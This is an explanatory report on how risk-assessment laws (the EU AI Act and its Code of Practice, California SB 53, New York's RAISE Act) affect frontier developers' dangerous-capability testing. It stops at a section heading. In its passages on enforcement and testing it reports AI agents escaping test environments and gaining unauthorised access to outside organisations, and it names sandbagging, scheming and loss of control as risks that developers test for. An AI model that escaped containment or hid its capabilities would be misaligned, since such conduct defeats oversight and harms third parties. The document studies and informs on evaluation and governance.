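# Have risk-assessment laws changed how frontier AI developers evaluate their models?

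## The legal duties, their dates and the regulators' powers

The few companies that build the most capable AI models usually test each new one before release. They check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might escape its operators' control. The companies began this testing voluntarily and set its terms themselves. The European Union's AI Act has required developers to assess severe risks since 2 August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest of them to publish and follow a plan for doing so since 1 January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start in 2027. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test some of these models, under agreements that no law requires.

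The laws' effect on testing depends partly on what they require, whom they cover and when they start to apply. Several of the requirements are looser than one might expect, and nobody could enforce the European ones for the first year.

### Basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and operate software. Legislators chose to identify these companies by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it is easier to measure than capability. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and classifies a developer above it as "large" if its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

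A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. In a simple evaluation for cyberattack, testers put a server on a closed network, plant a security flaw in it, and hide a short string of text in a file that only an administrator can open. They give the model a command line and tell it to recover the string, and a script checks the answer. The testers repeat this on, say, forty servers of rising difficulty and record the share that the model cracks. A model that cracks the hard servers could probably break into some real ones. The developer then compares the score with a threshold in its *safety framework*, a published document that sets out which risks the developer assesses, what results count as too dangerous and how it will respond to them.

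*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, and the score in the server example depends heavily on it. A model with one attempt and no tools might crack five servers, while the same model with ten attempts, network-scanning software and a better prompt might crack twenty. A reader who sees only the final score therefore cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing. A model might also refuse to attack anything, which leaves its ability unknown, so developers often test a *helpful-only model*, a version without the training that makes it refuse.

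A *system card*, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. A *Model Report* is a non-public risk-assessment document that some developers now give to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | Start date and coverage | What to test | How to elicit | Whom to give access | What to report | Maximum penalty |
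|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; providers of models with systemic risk (presumption above 10^25 operations) | Systemic risks, by state-of-the-art methods and adversarial testing | No rule | The AI Office, if it demands access | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
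| Code of Practice, Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 | July 2025; signatories | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the developer identifies | State of the art, at least matching realistic misusers | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Model Report and serious incidents, to the AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
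| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026; frontier developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties on large ones | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | No rule | Nobody; the developer discloses any third party's role | Public framework and release reports; incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027; same thresholds | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | No rule | Nobody; the framework must address third-party evaluation | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
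| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027; frontier developers | Similar to California | Similar to California | Independent auditors, who check compliance | Similar to California | – |
| Institute agreements (not law) | By agreement, from 2024 in the US; developers that opt in | What the institute and developer agree | The institute's own methods | The institute | No legal duty | None |

Article 55 applies to models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their providers must evaluate them with protocols that reflect the state of the art, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses (adversarial testing), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The article does not list specific tests or set a pass mark.

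The General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice sets out the duties in detail, mostly in its Safety and Security chapter. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it gains a recognised way of showing compliance with the Act. Others have to meet the same duties another way, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

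Measure 3.2 commits signatories to model evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for behaviour nobody predicted. The methods it lists as examples run from question sets to human uplift studies, experiments that compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Appendix 3 then adds conditions:

- Appendix 3.1 is about rigour. Results should be valid, and others should be able to reproduce them.
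- Appendix 3.2 is about elicitation. Developers should minimise the risk of drawing out too little, and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They should at least match what realistic misusers could achieve.
- Appendix 3.3 extends the testing to safeguards and how well they hold up.
- Appendix 3.4 requires qualified teams with enough time, computing power and access, including access to a helpful-only model where one exists.
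- Appendix 3.5 brings in independent external evaluators. A developer may go without them if its model is similarly safe to one already on record, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified.

Those exceptions give developers considerable discretion, because they make the initial safety comparison themselves. The phrase "state of the art" is also circular, because the companies the Code covers largely define it through their own practice. Still, no other instrument in the table has a rule on elicitation.

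SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it weighs the results before deployment, whether and how it uses third parties, and how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally. The company decides what those practices are. The statute doesn't require a biology test or set a minimum number of attempts, and a developer that used no external evaluator could comply by disclosing that. Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and any third party's part in them.

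California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company does not follow its own framework, for example by skipping a human uplift study it promised to run before release. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is a real change. It also makes a precise promise riskier to write than a vague one, and a company can revise a promise later as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law could in principle lock in good practice or encourage vague promises, and the text alone is not enough to tell which.

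New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the Californian model closely. The framework it requires must cover risk assessment, mitigation, deployment decisions, third-party evaluation and the security of model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned), according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. New York gives companies less time than California does to report a critical incident. The 72-hour deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must also alert a competent authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, and must still send the state the 72-hour report. Large developers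 must also send the state a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. Illinois adds independent compliance audits to a similar set of duties, according to a comparison in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which gives no penalty figure for Illinois. A compliance audit is narrower than an outside test of the model, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without judging whether those tests were any good.

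The institute agreements carry no penalties and have no public text with the force of law, but they let government scientists run their own tests. The American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who is covered

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. The extra duties for such models include notifying the Commission and ensuring the model's safety and security, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission notice reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles.

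Sources disagree about whether any developer has passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has written that no current model exceeds it, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 both do. If Brookings were right, SB 53 would have applied to almost no one when it took effect, although it also covers companies that have begun a training run of that size but not finished it. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders infer it from things like the number of chips and the length of the run, and their estimates can easily be off by a factor of two.

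The National Law Review points out that the compute total under the RAISE Act includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications as well as the original training run. SB 53 counts the same way. Developers have put growing effort into these later stages, so a model whose initial training falls below the threshold may exceed it once they are included. On Grok, Epoch's figure is more persuasive because it is an estimate for named models, and one model above the threshold is enough to refute "none". It does less to show that other companies' models are covered. Infobae and The Paypers assume they are, and both name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York.

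The revenue test matters more for smaller laboratories than for the leading companies. Under California's rules, a start-up with little revenue that used investors' money to train a model above 10^26 operations would have to produce a basic transparency report and incident reports, but would not have to publish a framework.

### A year of duties without enforcement

In Europe, providers have had to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A developer that ignored Article 55 in the autumn of 2025 was breaking the law but faced no immediate sanction.

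According to the Commission, the AI Office received information from providers in the interim and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Office has remarked that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because it still regards these dialogues as its first tool and formal powers as the option for cases where dialogue is not enough.

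A model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027. Release dates therefore matter when looking for the law's effects, because a thin evaluation might have been a breach if the model came out in late 2025 but not if it came out in early 2025. The 2026 amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, but did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

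Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so a developer deals with one regulator instead of 27. The Office can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require mitigation measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). As a last resort, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers the technical means by which providers must give the Commission access to a model, the choice of independent experts, and the steps that lead to a fine.

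The AI Office's staffing is a reason for some doubt about enforcement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) presents a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, as support for enforcement.

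### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, after a summer of security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

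Sources differ on when the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to Monday 24 August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview published on Wednesday 26 August, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirms that the Commission had used the powers that week. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports a Commission statement of 1 September. The 24th fits best, since 29 August was the Saturday of the weekend when Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn, and the 1 September statement was about letters already sent.

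Accounts of the Commission's letters differ, importantly, on who received which questions. The Commission said it had contacted "more than 30" companies, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models, without saying how many. She said the group of more than 30 was asked about copyright, in particular firms that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal approaches. Mondaq describes the same split, and Mätzler mentions additional Article 55 questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The safety inquiry was therefore probably much smaller than the headlines implied. Virkkunen added that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, so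 not receiving a letter is weak evidence about a company's conduct.

The Commission's safety questions asked how developers protect their models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Going by Euractiv's interview, the first formal use of the Act on safety therefore included a question about external evaluation, which is the subject of the Code's most demanding and least tested commitment.

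Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies must supply what the Commission formally requests, Euractiv explains, but if a company does not reply, the Commission has to send a further request before it can fine the company for not replying. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission is preparing for this by building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report from the German technology site Heise.

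In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Several outlets called this an investigation. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude these models because they were still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, the Act becomes applicable.

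The Act's text partly supports both sides. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". An agent loose on the internet is certainly in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these escapes. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The dispute matters for evaluation practice because it is over whether the Act covers the testing itself or only the resulting product. California and New York avoid part of the problem because their reporting duties explicitly cover internal use.

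By 4 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, though Bloomberg reported that it planned to open them against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The duties had applied for sixteen months and the enforcement powers for four, and no developer had paid a fine under Article 55.

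### New York's registration and the threat of federal override

New York has been preparing to enforce its RAISE Act before the law takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and on 10 November the state opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will receive their reports. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The Act does not require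 developers to give the centre their unreleased models, so its usefulness as a tester will depend on what they choose to share.

Congress or the courts could still override the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order itself cannot repeal a state law. When New York opened its portal eleven months after the order, SB 53 was still in force and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on schedule.

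## Practice before the duties, and how a change could be traced to them

By the time the European duties took effect in August 2025, the leading developers had been testing their models for dangerous capabilities for about two years. The laws have changed evaluation only if practice now differs from what it would have been without them. This is hard to establish because the companies' own documents already contained much of what the laws require.

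### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories agreed to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), using their own staff and outsiders, and to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous control of other systems. They also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and to publish their safety evaluations. The companies meant to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

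Safety frameworks date from the same year. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea, and Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Its central promises are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security and add safeguards before release.

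Sixteen companies then agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

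The Seoul wording on outside testing is looser. Companies should consider the results of independent evaluators, again "as appropriate", and explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models. A company that allowed no outside testing could keep this promise by saying so, much as it could under SB 53. The Seoul text also lets a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and California's 30-day rule on framework changes makes a similar promise a legal duty.

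*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with published frameworks by September 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by March 2025. The Seoul deadline is the most likely reason for the increase. Of the twelve companies, nine defined capability thresholds, nine said when or how often they would evaluate their models, and seven said they intended to draw out a model's full capabilities.

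### How far they kept the promises

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese ones, did not publish a qualifying framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six companies with no framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's document concerned AI that runs on devices. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

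Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic check on the White House promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories met each indicator. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators.

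All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every risk area named in the commitment, and only they had shared non-public information with the government, through their 2024 agreements with CAISI's predecessor. Because an indicator scored zero whenever Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, a low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it.

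The frameworks had a different weakness, which was that many of them committed companies to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its word. The wording of the frameworks is more useful evidence than the scores. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, which is a hard promise to break, and none committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance.

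Some companies broke specific commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management group SaferAI, pointed out in a talk that Google had released Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI its deep research feature, well before publishing a system card, so outsiders could not tell whether the tests had been done before release (Campos (2025), *The EU Code of Practice*).

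Some frameworks also got weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to external red-teaming of its safeguards with a sentence about material it "may" provide to outside teams. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework defined one threshold as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0, which replaced it during 2025, refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates", which makes it much harder to compare an evaluation result with the threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that neither company explained its changes clearly, and that a company's internal practice can stay the same when its framework becomes vaguer.

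### The Oxford mapping

In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), which compares company documents with the coming European rules. For each measure in the Safety and Security section of the Code's third draft (Commitments II.1 to II.16), Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, for relevant passages. They covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and found relevant text from at least five companies for most of the measures.

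The mapping establishes that most of the draft Code's measures had some precedent in company practice, but the finding is easy to overstate. Five companies out of more than a dozen may be a minority, and they need not be the same five for each measure. A relevant passage also need not satisfy the measure. If a draft measure called for independent external evaluators, a company's statement that it sometimes consults outside experts would be relevant but would fall well short. Stelling and colleagues offered no view on legal compliance, and they worked from a draft of the Code. The final text differs, for example in dropping the whistleblower provisions.

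Soder and Prović (2025) reached the same view in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief from the think tank Interface. They read the Code as an effort to formalise norms that were already emerging internationally and give them legal weight.

Others emphasised what was new in the Code. As the final version came out, Henry Papadatos argued in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four of the Code's default risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's omitted loss of control. He also wrote that companies often skipped risk modelling, which means writing down how a model could lead to harm, and risk estimation, which means putting a probability and a severity on that harm. As an example of risk estimation, Campos said a developer might put the chance that someone misuses its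 model to kill more than a thousand people at between 1 and 10 percent. He knew of no company that published such figures.

These accounts are more consistent than they seem, and the people behind them overlap. Papadatos and Lily Stelling have both worked at SaferAI, and Campos is a co-author of the Oxford mapping. Campos said companies were "cherry picking" practices, with one covering persuasion and another covering cyberattack. The framework scores fit this description. A company that combined the best provision on each criterion from the twelve companies' frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most of the Code's content existed somewhere in the industry by mid-2025, but no single company did all of it.

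### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Comparing practice before and after a law measures two things at once:

observed change = the law's effect + the change that would have happened anyway

When a law copies existing practice, companies would usually have done some of what it requires anyway. Someone who compared September 2024 with September 2025 would find that the number of published frameworks had tripled to twelve and might credit the AI Act, although all of them were out by March 2025. Conversely, a company that already ran every test in the Code would show no change, even if it would have cut back without the Code. The Code may also have spread practices from some companies to others, which an industry-wide list of practices would miss.

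Changes in the frameworks are hard to count. METR's *Common Elements* tallied the provisions of twelve frameworks in March 2025, before the European duties began, and again in December, after they had begun. The same seven frameworks included a commitment to full elicitation both times, while the number with accountability provisions, such as oversight by boards or third parties, rose from ten to twelve. Four of the six additions across the whole tally belong to Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, but METR's index records no update to any of those companies' documents, so METR probably read the same text a little more generously the second time. The other two additions belong to xAI, which is also no longer listed among the companies that specify when they evaluate.

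### Five tests of attribution

Showing that a law caused a change in how developers evaluate their models takes more than comparing their practice before and after the law. Five tests can help, though each has a different weakness.

The timing of a change can suggest that a law caused it, but it can also mislead. If a developer's system cards never mentioned outside testers before August 2025 and always named one from September onwards, the change would fit the date of the European duty. But companies saw the rules coming. The Code took about ten months to draft, with workshops that included the developers, so a company might have hired testers in March 2025 because it had read a draft. A before-and-after comparison would count that change as voluntary even though the law caused it. The Code, the European duties, SB 53 and the Commission's enforcement powers also arrived within about a year,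 so a change at almost any point falls within a few months of one of them. Effects can arrive late as well. In August 2025, Campos guessed that companies would be meeting about three quarters of the Code's commitments by mid-2026.

*Specificity* means that the practices a law requires should change while others stay the same. For example, a developer that already tests for biological and cyber risks might add tests for harmful manipulation, which is on the Code's list, but none for unlawful discrimination at scale, which appears in Nvidia's framework but isn't one of the Code's four default risks. That pattern would point to the Code more than to a general rise in caution. However, the drafters chose practices that many experts already favoured, so a company improving on its own would probably choose the same ones. The test works best on the parts of the Code that were new, such as probability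 estimates, but those belong in the Model Report, which the public doesn't see. Campos doubted that the estimates would appear in the published summaries. The test is of little use for SB 53, because the statute prescribes no particular evaluation.

A test based on *coverage* compares companies instead of practices. If two developers had similar models, but only one sold in the EU and only that one started to estimate risks numerically, the law would be the natural explanation. Few such pairs exist. According to Soder and Prović, the Code is meant to capture between 5 and 15 providers at any time, and the companies outside the law's reach tend to be smaller or to build weaker models. A covered company may also apply the change outside the EU. Papadatos expects many to find it easier to run one process worldwide than several.

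Comparing the Code's signatories with companies that refused to sign doesn't solve this. Meta had not signed as of August 2025, but Article 55 binds it anyway. Companies that sign early may also already differ from the rest. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven White House signatories averaged 69 percent on their indicators and the next eight about 45 percent. They suspected that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a study that treated signing as the cause would have mistaken earlier habits for an effect of the commitments.

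Sometimes a company gives its reason for a change, and this *documentary trace* can be strong evidence. A system card might state that the developer added a test of resistance to shutdown to meet Measure 3.2 of the Code. But a company can easily cite a law for work it was already doing. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but we can't tell from its existence alone whether any test changed. A missing citation is also weak evidence that the law had no effect, because lawyers may prefer that a company not describe its conduct in a regulator's terms. The best trace would be a dated record of a decision that includes the alternative the company had been considering. Campos gave weaker, second-hand evidence when he said that, to his surprise, company representatives had ranked the Code far above voluntary commitments such as Seoul in their priorities.

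The last test, *persistence*, applies when a practice continues after the developer drops the promise behind it. Suppose a developer deletes its commitment to outside testing from its framework but still brings in outside testers for every new model it sells in Europe. The voluntary promise can no longer explain the testing, but the Code might. Habit, customers or insurers might explain it too, and the practice can shrink while keeping its name, as when a three-week outside test becomes a three-day one. Dropping a promise isn't always a retreat either, because the White House commitments were meant to give way to regulation, and a company may drop a promise because a law has replaced it.

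Changes at xAI and Anthropic are candidates for this test. xAI signed the Code, which calls for external evaluators, in the same period that it weakened its own commitment to external red-teaming. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause from its policy in February 2026 and published a long explanation. The test has a design problem in California, because SB 53 enforces only what a developer's framework contains. If a developer continued a practice after removing it from its framework, that would be evidence of some cause other than the law.

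The tests are stronger together. For example, timing and specificity would be fairly persuasive if several developers that had never estimated probabilities began to do so within months of one another. A document from even one of them linking the change to the duties would help a good deal.

### The law as a floor

A law can also keep practice from getting worse, which a before-and-after comparison would miss. Suppose a developer gave outside testers three weeks with each model in 2025, and competition would have cut this to one week by 2026. If a legal duty keeps it at three weeks, the law has added two weeks of testing per model even though the comparison shows no change.

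There is reason to expect that kind of pressure, because several frameworks tie a company's standards to those of its rivals. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to weigh how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on deployment. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had gone ahead without equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Stelling and colleagues point out that under such clauses one company's lower standard becomes the new reference point for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has defended some flexibility of this kind, arguing that fixed thresholds would put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals pressed ahead. A duty that binds all of them removes that disadvantage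 in the areas it covers.

How much protection the minimum standard gives depends on who can change it. In California, each company sets its own and can lower it by revising its framework. The Code's minimum is harder for one company to change, but because it rests on the "state of the art", it could fall if practice weakened across the industry. The first year without fines may explain the timing of the weaker frameworks of 2025. Campos expected the Code to do more to raise best practice than to raise the minimum. He thought the least careful companies would do as little as they could get away with, and that the EU alone would struggle to make them do more.

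Researchers can still test for a floor effect, in which the law keeps companies from cutting back on evaluations they already do, by running the specificity test in reverse. If a company neglected promises that no law covers, such as its White House commitment to research AI's risks to society, but kept up its testing for biological and cyber risks, the law would be a plausible reason for the difference. So would the company's fear of being blamed for an attack, which would favour the same tests.

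## What developers test

The leading American developers tested for much the same dangers in 2026 as in the first half of 2025. They were already testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research and deceptive behaviour by models before the European legal duties began. The main addition is harmful manipulation, which is the change that a law most plausibly explains. OpenAI, however, stopped tracking that risk in April 2025 and has not publicly resumed.

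### Risk areas before and after August 2025

Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) presents the pre-deployment tests as work done under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary safety framework. The tests covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, autonomous AI research and signs of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

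OpenAI covered a similar range. Version 2 of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from 15 April 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). It tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) among its secondary research topics. Meta's framework did not cover loss of control at that time. xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, so there is little to compare.

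The best source for 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which describes what nine companies had published by 3 June 2026 about testing their flagship models.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Scheming and loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but outside the RSP |
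| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a threshold |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social engineering only, as a cyber test |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | None reported | Deception benchmark | Sycophancy benchmark |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | A score, but not as a risk test | None reported | None reported | None reported |
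| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

"None reported" means that the developer published nothing, though the EU AI Office may know more from a confidential Model Report. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Grok 4.1's card dates from November 2025 and part of the Google row comes from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, which the Gemini 3.1 Pro card cites for details. Mistral, the only European company in the table, reported no dangerous-capability tests, so being based in Europe is not enough to make a developer publish them.

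Much of the 2026 programme predates the legal duties, as Google's tests show. Its AI-research test is RE-Bench, a public set of research-engineering tasks from 2024 that each take a person several hours. The cyber tests draw on a framework published in March 2025, and the tests of stealth and situational awareness (whether a model can tell what setting it is in) come from a May 2025 paper. The companies had also promised much of this coverage at the White House and in Seoul. Comparing these four areas before and after the law therefore shows little change that can be attributed to it, though the law may still keep developers from dropping tests.

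Companies marked "Yes" in the table also reached very different conclusions. On biological and chemical weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" capability, one level below its top category. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to an attack. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its first threshold because the instructions it gave still lacked enough detail at critical stages. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way about Opus 4.7 and known weapons, and concluded that the model needed the company's stricter protections. Each company sets its own threshold, so developers can test for the same danger and disagree about whether similar models pose it.

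Tests of AI research ability vary even more. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments and on 20 problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in its models' pace of improvement and found none. Its staff also judged whether Opus 4.7 could replace senior researchers. Google ran RE-Bench except for two tasks that need internet access. Outsiders could repeat Google's test but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's bugs are internal.

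One change in loss-of-control testing is its timing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release, describes a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use an early version widely. Anthropic had not done this before. It said that early signs of the model's capabilities had worried it, and that it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. SB 53 had begun to require summaries of risk from internal use a few weeks earlier, so the law may have contributed, although Anthropic's stated reason was its concern about the model.

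### Harmful manipulation

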